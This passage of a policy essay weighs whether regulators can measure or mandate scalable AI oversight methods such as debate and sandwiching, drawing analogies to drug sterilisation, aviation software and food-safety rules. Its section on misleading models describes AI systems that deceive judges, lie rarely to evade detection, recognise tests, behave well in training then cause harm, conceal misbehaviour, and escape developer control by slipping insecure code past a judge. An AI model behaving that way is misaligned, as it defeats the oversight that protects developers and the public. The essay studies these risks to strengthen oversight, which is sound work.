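Each p is the probability the judge assigns to an answer after the model has argued for it. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge assigns 0.8 to the true answer when the model defends it, and 0.6 to the false answer when the model defends that, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything assigns 1 to both answers, so the score is zero. A positive score means the model does better by arguing for the true answer.

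They tried the measure on 100 grade-school math problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model, and stronger models did the arguing, some of them with a calculator. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which gives a scale from −2 to 2:

| What the judge received | Average agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the possible answers | 1.24 |
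| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| A conversation with a consultant on one side | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than the judge's unaided opinion. The fall with a consultant is more striking. Asking questions seems to have made the judge easier to mislead, whereas a written argument for one side had almost no effect. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, perhaps because the problems were too easy to need them.

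This was a small demonstration with a single judge model, so its numbers are a poor basis for a legal limit. The measure is still useful because it distinguishes good oversight from trust in a model that happens to be right. A rule based on it would require developers to show that their judges accept true arguments and resist false ones.

### Whether two laboratories would get the same score

Human judges' scores vary a great deal. Among the ten people who worked without AI in Recchia and colleagues' second study, scores ranged from 50% to about 90%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If two laboratories each recruited four people from such a group, as many as Bowman and colleagues used for each result, their averages would typically differ by about 7 points, even with identical questions and methods. This difference means a developer could fail in one laboratory and pass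 in the other.

The same people may also perform differently from week to week. In the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with varying amounts of AI help. The researchers repeated their baseline experiment alongside the new ones because performance might depend on the time of day or week. They asked for 256 hours of rating per study but got an average of 185, from about 80 active raters.

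Larger groups would fix much of this. With 100 judges in each laboratory, the typical difference would fall to between 1 and 2 points. A regulator would also have to specify how to recruit and train judges, how much time they get, and whether they learn the correct answers as they work.

A regulation would also have to specify the calculation. On Bowman and colleagues' MMLU results, the formula for performance gap recovered gives about 0.55 for individuals and 0.50 for the group vote. These figures use an expert score of 90%, which is only an estimate. If the expert score were 85%, the figure for individuals would rise to 0.65. The Federal Test Procedure settled comparable choices for exhaust emissions by prescribing a formula and its weights.

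Another option is to use an AI model as the judge, as Kenton and Pallavi Sudhir did with their colleagues. Every laboratory could run an identical copy with the same settings, so scores would vary much less. Like the crash-test dummy, such a judge would be a standard substitute for a varied human population, and it would need the same kind of evidence that its responses match those of people. A debate method might persuade GPT-4o mini of the truth but leave a tired employee confused. A regulator could check for this by running some of the same debates with human judges.

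Making the experiments repeatable is therefore mostly a matter of specifying them precisely and paying for them. A court that applied Judge Peck's standard literally might still object to small random differences in the results, but the experiments' faults are much like those of the 1972 dummy, and researchers already know how to reduce them.

### From accurate judgments to good behavior

The simplified sandwiching experiment that Bowman and colleagues used shows whether overseers judged correctly, which is only one of the four things an inspector might want to know about a model. Bowman and colleagues did not train the model on the participants' judgments. They expected that developers could do so, given enough conversations and a large enough model, but did not test this.

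Recchia and colleagues tried to turn good human judging into better AI performance. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best freelance researchers had investigated questions, then had it produce similar investigations of new questions. GPT-4o answered no more accurately after reading these than when asked directly. In an earlier attempt, they gave GPT-3.5 a participant's conversation and told it to question itself in the same way. The best conversation raised its accuracy from 75% to about 85%, and none of the others did as well. These attempts mainly tested whether a model could imitate a good judge, not whether a model trained by good judges would behave well, but they suggest that successful oversight does not automatically yield a useful training signal.

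Weak-to-strong experiments go a step further by training the student and then measuring it. The student might still do well on the measured task and badly on others. Anthropic's result with Claude Sonnet suggests that a method can also fail to transfer from one model to another. Anthropic's later *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging."

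Cotra's full design would answer much of this objection. Non-experts train a model, and experts compare it with one trained under their own supervision, so the study measures how a finished model behaves on the chosen task. Such a study costs far more to run than a test of a few hundred multiple-choice questions. A regulator approving an oversight method could reasonably require one for each important use, and require it again when developers moved to a much larger model.

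*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a more realistic task. A user who lacks the expertise to specify or check a piece of software tries to guide a strong model toward what they want. An expert who took no part in producing the result then rates how closely it matches the user's intention. For a developer whose customers will use a model to write software, this is a better test than an exam question, though the score depends on the expert's judgment.

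### Models that try to mislead

Most of the models in these experiments made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone, so a method that works on them could fail against a model that lies on purpose. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants gave the right answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they did so by noticing that the model contradicted itself, combining its answers to different questions, or both. In another 20, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model whose false answers were consistent with each other.

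Defenders of debate have a good partial answer. Debate includes deception by design, since one of the two debaters has to defend the wrong answer as persuasively as it can. Bowman and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because even a normally honest model gives the judge practice against skillful misleading arguments. The agent score difference also depends on this deception, since calculating it requires a run in which the model argues for a falsehood.

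But a model that lies on instruction may not behave like one with its own reasons to lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume today's models can imitate dishonest behavior reasonably well. An instructed debater tries to win every time, whereas a model with its own reasons to lie could avoid detection by arguing honestly in 999 cases and lying only in the one that mattered. It could also recognize the experiment as a test and behave better than it would with customers.

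A lie that rare would barely change an average score, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should also look at a method's worst results. One piece of insecure code that gets past the judge could be enough for a model to copy itself out of the developer's control. Finding the worst case would require people or models to search for arguments that fool the judge, much as attackers search for gaps in a model's safeguards. A failed search would not prove that no such arguments exist.

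Cotra raised the most serious version of this problem herself. A capable model might act helpfully throughout training because it knew it was being trained, then cause harm afterward. She called it a weakness that her proposal did not address this directly. She replied that milder forms of the behavior would probably appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that researchers could learn from them. The attempt to conceal misbehavior that METR described in GPT-5.6 Sol fits that expectation. But some dangerous models may not show a milder version of the same fault first, especially if developers train away the signs they can see.

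### When no expert has the answer

Even experts do not always provide a clear standard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the task of deciding whether a new AI agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. An oversight method might divide this task into smaller questions, such as how much weight to give an experiment on a different model. Most existing methods assume that one person can answer each question clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about how much that experiment matters, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Dividing the task still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but it may not give an inspector a correct answer to score anyone against.

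A commenter on Cotra's post said of her health example that people mostly agree on what good medical advice looks like. A method that succeeds there may not help with questions where people disagree about values.

The larger difficulty is that sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model at the task. Once the model surpasses them all, nobody can supply the expert score or train the strong ceiling on answers known to be correct.

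Defenders can answer that a series of experiments may reveal a trend. Researchers can pair judges of different ability with models of different strength, measure how well oversight works at each gap, and extrapolate to a gap they cannot test. Cotra saw no particular reason why a method that had already worked in many fields and for people at many skill levels would stop working just as a model went from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. That argument is strong for a small step but weakens with each further step, because a judge who can follow most of a model's argument today may be unable to follow any of a later model's argument.

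Suppose judges agree with the experts 90% of the time when the model is one step more capable than they are, 87% at two steps and 84% at three. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 81% at the fourth step, where no expert can check. But the three results are also consistent with a drop to 50% there, if the model's arguments become too complicated for the judges. More measurements at small gaps would make the line more precise without ruling out the drop.

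Two debate studies give some evidence on how oversight changes with ability. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, in which AI judges decided debates about reading comprehension and factual questions. More capable judges won more often, and their success stayed about the same when the debaters became more capable. This suggests that stronger debaters did not overwhelm the judge, but the questions did not get harder as the models improved, so a capable judge may simply have known more of the answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the truth had a larger advantage when debaters were more persuasive. However, they tested only five versions of the debating model and one judge, and they warn that the trend may not hold for models beyond human ability.

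A better study would make the tasks harder as the models became stronger. It would also test the forecast by hiding the results at the largest gap that experts can check and predicting them from the results at smaller gaps. If these predictions succeeded across many tasks, a regulator would have some reason to trust a prediction for a gap too large for experts to check. The regulator still couldn't test that prediction directly, whereas EPA could have driven a car for the full 50,000 miles when a court wanted similar proof of its emissions forecast in 1973.

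Cotra offered three ways to check oversight beyond the best human experts:

- **Assisted experts:** Researchers could give experts and ordinary people the same AI tools and compare the models that each group trained. If the method worked, the experts' extra knowledge should make little difference. Agreement would be encouraging, although both groups could fall for the same false argument.
- **Hindsight:** For a task such as picking stocks, they could wait a year and see which prices rose. She considered it dangerous to rely entirely on outcomes, because a sufficiently capable AI might eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them.
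- **Internal evidence:** They could try to learn from a model's internal workings why it made a decision. She suggested starting with a Go-playing program, to see whether the tools taught professional players anything new about the game.

Until one of these checks proves reliable, a regulator could approve an oversight method only up to the largest gap that anyone has tested. A developer whose new model exceeded that gap would need new evidence before relying on the method. This would work in a field such as contract law as long as good lawyers can still find the model's mistakes. Once nobody in a field can find them, the approval would lapse, and the developer would have no experiment that could renew it.

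## The reply from process verification

Under process verification, a regulator that can't measure the result of oversight can still check whether developers did the work. It could order them to hold debates, keep records and have people review a share of a model's output, then send inspectors to see whether they complied. Governments already regulate food, sterile drugs and aircraft software partly this way, because tests of the finished product would miss too much.

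### When a required process makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output. A management-based rule applies to the planning, a design standard to the acting and a performance standard to the output. The best choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the output and how much firms resemble one another:

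| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Output is cheap to measure | Performance or design standard | Performance standard |
| Output is hard to measure | Design standard | Management-based rule |

A government can sometimes calculate an output without measuring it. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of carbon dioxide, which a regulator can estimate from what a plant uses. No similar formula turns hours of human review into the probability that a model is honest, so AI oversight belongs in the bottom row. It also belongs on the right, since developers change their methods from one model to the next.

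Coglianese and Lazer add two conditions. The government must understand its goal in general terms, and it must be able to check and enforce the planning, the follow-through or both. They also call the bottom right cell perhaps the most challenging situation for a regulator. A management-based rule is therefore the table's recommendation for that cell mainly because the alternatives are worse.

Coglianese and Crum make a similar case for AI. They call management-based regulation "arguably the only" strategy that can handle models with so many uses. Under their proposal, a developer would document what its system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, set up procedures to reduce those risks, and keep revising them. Regulators could read the documents and training information and order outside audits.

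One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona street at night in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. That is plausible, although it is much easier to name the missing test after a crash than to pick it beforehand from hundreds of possible conditions.

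They also compare an AI model to a dog, which may bite because its owner trained it to, because the owner trained it badly, or because it ignores commands. Reviewing a developer's plans could help with the first two cases. If a social media company trains its algorithm only to maximize viewing time, its documents may show that. The third case is harder, because a developer can have good goals and a sensible plan and still produce a model that does something else.

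### Sterile drugs

Suppose 1% of the vials in a batch of an injectable drug contain bacteria, and a laboratory tests 20 of them. The chance that all 20 are clean is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The contaminated batch would pass about four times in five. The laboratory would have to test about 300 vials for a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one, and the test destroys every vial. For drugs sterilized by heat, the usual goal is at most a one-in-a-million chance that a unit is contaminated. Demonstrating that by sampling would require testing about three million vials and finding them all clean.

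US regulations require drugmakers to validate their sterilization processes, which means producing documented evidence that a process works reliably. Inspectors can then check that the drugmaker followed the process for each batch.

This looks like a good precedent for AI, but the validation depends on measurement. At a constant temperature, heat kills roughly the same proportion of bacterial spores every minute. If D is the number of minutes needed to kill 90% of them, then after t minutes:

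expected survivors = starting number × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose D is 1.5 minutes and there are a million spores at the start. After 9 minutes, one should survive on average. After 18 minutes, the expected number is one in a million. A typical validation works like this:

1. A laboratory heats spores for different lengths of time and counts the survivors to find D.
2. Engineers put temperature sensors throughout a load to find the part that heats most slowly.
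3. They place packets of unusually heat-resistant spores there, run the sterilizer and try to grow any survivors.
4. During production, the drugmaker records the time and temperature of each batch.

An inspector who reads the production records is verifying a process, but those records are informative only because of the first three steps. Nobody directly observes a contamination rate of one in a million either. Engineers extrapolate it from survival counts that follow the formula over a wide range, and they test with spores that are harder to kill than most of the bacteria likely to be on a vial.

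AI evaluators have neither advantage. The flaws they plant in models may be easier to find than natural ones, and nobody has found a reliable formula for how quickly undetected misbehavior falls as a developer increases oversight.

### Aircraft software

Aviation is a better precedent for the reply, because regulators approve software without measuring how often it will fail. Their target for failures that could cause a catastrophe is no more than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand test rigs running continuously.

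Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, an industry standard that sets objectives for how companies develop and check software. The most critical software must meet 71 of them. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and someone other than the author must do much of the checking. When a decision in the code depends on several conditions, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

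Meeting all 71 objectives does not give regulators a failure rate. They rely instead on expert judgment that meeting the objectives prevents errors, and on a long record of flights in which certified software has rarely caused a fatal accident. A defender of process verification can fairly say that a government once had to adopt such a standard before that record existed.

But aviation engineers can write down what each part of the code should do and test whether it does. Developers do not write a language model's billions of parameters to a specification, so there is no similar list of small requirements to check.

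Good engineering can implement a bad requirement. Software on Boeing's 737 MAX could repeatedly push the plane's nose down based on a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The software had largely done what its specification called for. Investigators could trace the crashes to the software because crashes are conspicuous and planes carry recorders. If an AI model gave bad advice and nobody noticed, its developer might never learn that the requirements had been wrong.

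### Food-safety and pollution-prevention plans

Inspectors at American meat plants used to rely largely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect them, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture ordered meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant has to identify the steps at which it can control a hazard and set a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature for cooking. It then has to monitor those steps, correct any deviation and keep records.

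There is some evidence that such rules work. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to adopt these plans. They also cite a 2007 study by Bennear that found lower toxic air pollution in states that required factories to plan for pollution prevention. Both studies support the reply, but researchers could judge the plans only because somebody had counted illnesses and emissions. An equivalent study of AI oversight would need a count of misaligned behavior.

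Massachusetts required factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry out the plans. According to Coglianese and Lazer, about 80% of the factories in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. This is weaker evidence than a measured fall in pollution because the factories were reporting on themselves, a single small project was enough to count, and some factories would have made the changes anyway.

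Inspection has been a persistent problem. Coglianese and Lazer describe two federal programs, drawing on reports from Congress's audit office:

- **Fish:** The Food and Drug Administration visited each processor about once a year and usually looked at one product line. In about half of the visits that line was not running, so inspectors could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it.
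- **Meat and poultry:** The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said that reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years.

The meat inspectors' problem is more worrying for AI. A government can hire more people to visit fish processors, but few experts could judge a leading developer's oversight plan, and the developers employ many of them.

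Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Coglianese's later support for using them as a main strategy for AI may be consistent with this, because environmental agencies can often measure pollution and so have better options. But the earlier conclusion means that a government choosing this approach for AI should expect modest results.

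Besides relying on plans, the Department of Agriculture set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* and tested meat samples. Those tests were too slow and sparse to protect consumers by themselves, but they gave some indication of whether the plans were working. Behavioral audits and incident counts could do the same for AI, even if neither is good enough to serve as the whole rule.

### Reasons not to look for problems

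A firm may avoid an analysis if it fears what the regulator will do with the findings. Coglianese and Lazer give an example. Suppose an analysis has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the firm, so its expected value is $100,000. If it costs less than that, the firm will do it voluntarily. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that it uncovers a problem that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The expected value becomes:

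0.10 × $1 million − 0.10 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm is now better off not looking for problems. An AI developer would have the same incentive if it had to fix every sign of deception that its own research revealed but did not have to do the research. A law would therefore have to require developers to look for deception as well as fix what they find.

Even then, a company can do the required analysis and leave out hazards that inspectors are unlikely to notice. This undercuts the main advantage of management-based rules, which is that firms know their own risks best. Whistleblower protection helps because employees may know what the company left out.

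### What inspectors could check at an AI developer

An inspector could look at several kinds of evidence about oversight, and each would leave an important question open:

| Evidence | What an inspector could confirm | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Which data, graders and rewards shaped the model | Whether the training had the intended effect |
| Oversight logs | How much work reviewers checked, what they flagged and how the developer responded | How many problems the reviewers missed |
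| Safety case | Whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence | Whether that evidence predicts behavior in use |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people follow the written procedure | Whether the procedure works |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes Korbak and colleagues' outline of a safety case based on AI control, meaning safeguards that should work even if the model tries to get around them. According to the paper, nobody has yet demonstrated a complete safety case of this kind.

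They also describe a way to learn something from an inspection that is not in the logs. In "oversight red-teaming," proposed by Chan and colleagues, a company tells an AI system to sabotage an experiment and checks whether its own normal oversight catches the attempt. This goes beyond process verification because it measures a result, although only for sabotage that someone has thought to request.

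Many of these checks need more than an annual visit. Coglianese and Lazer point out that an inspector can confirm on an occasional visit that a plant has bought refrigeration equipment, but may need to be there almost constantly to know whether workers keep surfaces clean. Much of AI oversight is like the cleaning, since a developer could review its model's work carefully for one week a year and approve it without reading it the rest of the time.

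That is a good argument for embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company for an extended period. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them. Brundage and colleagues have proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. From the second level up, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff about how procedures work in practice.

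Access alone does not make evaluators independent. Coglianese and Lazer warn that outside auditors probably have a reason to go easy on the firms that choose and pay them. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on all developers. It would also have to make sure the auditors could not only follow the plan but also evaluate it, which the meat inspectors could not do.

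Existing certificates fall well short of this. Anthropic and OpenAI hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues write that audits under the standard check whether management processes exist but not whether staff understand what they are building.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues' own proposal responds to the growing share of research that AI does. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve work without understanding it, so their proposal would test that person's understanding.

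A comprehension audit would work as follows:

1. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as little human review.
2. They study the code, results and records before they tell the people responsible.
3. They question the team for perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work but not to analyze it or answer questions.
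4. For each important aspect, at least one person has to show that they understood it when the team approved the work.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to stop releasing or using any system that depends on the work until it fixes the problem.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to find at least one failure:

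| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the vials, but here a small sample can be enough because the auditors are looking for a widespread loss of understanding. Seventeen audits would almost certainly find at least one failure if a quarter of a company's work were poorly understood, but would find one only about 58% of the time if the share were 5%.

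A more fundamental limit of the proposal is that the team would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behavior beyond what experts in the field generally know. That exemption is reasonable, because nearly everyone would fail without it, but it leaves out much of what alignment researchers are trying to discover. Researchers could understand every line of their training code and still not know that the resulting model lies when it expects nobody to check.

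The audits would still be useful. If nobody on a team can explain how its monitoring software works, that is a good reason to pause, whatever the results of a behavioral test. But the grade depends on the auditors' judgment, so a court that insisted on Judge Peck's definition of "objective" would probably not accept it as a compliance test. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing a different standard into the law, as legislatures do when they require financial audits.

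### What the rules require in late 2026

Current rules mostly tell developers to make plans, follow them and report what happens.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces those risks and how it uses outside evaluators, but the law does not require it to hire any. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

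Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, SB 53 therefore requires both planning and implementation, unlike the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. But the fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. A promise to review "a suitable sample" of sessions is much harder to break than a promise to review 5% of them.

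New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Another California measure, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enroll with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to hold accountable, but it does not give them a way to determine whether a model is safe.

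The EU's Code of Practice goes further on outside checks. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a risk framework, evaluate their most capable models and explain to the AI Office why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The code gives examples of safeguards, such as monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, but lets companies choose suitable ones.

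The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which invites companies to submit unreleased models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

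Voluntary rules sometimes become binding. Liu's main example is a cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014. Federal agencies had to adopt it from 2017, and the White House could question the budgets of those that did not. By contrast, a voluntary set of consumer privacy principles from 2012 never became law, because the government had no similar leverage over private companies. Liu thinks federal purchasing could provide such leverage over AI developers. That leverage seems more likely to work for record-keeping and audits than for a costly oversight method, since a developer could give up some government contracts if compliance cost more than the contracts were worth.

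None of these rules requires a particular method of scalable oversight, such as debate or AI-assisted critique. The fourth step of the argument against a mandate is therefore about a kind of rule that these governments have not adopted. It still applies in a weaker form to the plans, because an official who reads a developer's framework has no accepted test of whether the methods in it work.

### Whether developers already use scalable oversight

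Bodkin and colleagues write that there is no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. If they are right, a mandate would make developers adopt methods that none of them is known to use on a commercial model.

The claim appears to be correct for debate. Published studies test debate on exam questions, math problems and similar tasks, and no developer appears to have said that it trains a commercial model by having a person judge debates. But developers keep many of their methods secret, so some may have tried it without saying so.

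The claim is too strong for scalable oversight in the broader sense. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had begun work on adding AI critics to the process people use to grade its models' answers. Anthropic has long trained Claude partly on feedback from an AI model that applies written principles. Bodkin and colleagues themselves cite a description of Anthropic's programming practices by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, in which automatic reviews are one of the main safeguards on AI-written code. All of these practices use AI to check work that people could not fully check alone.

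The distinction affects how a legislature would word a rule. If it ordered developers to use "scalable oversight," most could probably claim they already comply. If it ordered them to use debate, inspectors would have no established practice to compare a developer's records with. Someone would first have to decide how long a debate lasts, who judges it and which outputs need one.

### Validating an oversight process

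The main objection to process verification is that a developer can follow a required process perfectly and get nothing from it. If the developer dropped a better method to pay for the required one, the result could be worse than wasted money.

Some critics of testing propose alternatives that still depend on assessing results. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that tests before release cannot anticipate every task, tool and setting. He proposes an "AI Safety Management System" centered on continuous, independent assessment of how models behave in real use. Although this sounds like a management-based rule, it would still require someone to recognize bad behavior. Stoica co-founded Arena, a company that ranks AI models, and may benefit from more demand for evaluation.

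The sterile-drug example gives defenders of process verification a better answer. Sandwiching experiments could test debate the way spores test a sterilizer. The regulator would approve a method only under the conditions researchers had tested, and inspectors would then check that those conditions were met.

Suppose an experiment found that trained judges caught 95% of serious flaws in a model's code when they spent 20 minutes on each debate, but only 60% when they spent 5. A rule could require at least 20 minutes. If a developer's logs showed an average of 4 minutes, the regulator could fine it without testing whether the finished model was aligned. The fine would rest on a measured difference, as would a fine on a drugmaker that ran its sterilizer too briefly.

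Validating debate with experiments is better than requiring it just because it sounds sensible, but the validation would not last as well as it does for drugs. The spores in a sterilizer will be about as hard to kill next year as they are now, whereas next year's model will be more capable and may produce flaws that the same judges miss. The regulator would have to keep repeating the experiments, including on the models that customers use.

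A regulator could not validate an oversight method this way in fields where experts can no longer supply the right answers. It could still require records, outside access, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. These cost little compared with expert review of a model's work, and they would help investigators find out what went wrong under any oversight method. The case for ordering developers to spend heavily on debate in such a field would be much weaker, because neither the developer nor the inspector could tell how many flaws the judges were missing.
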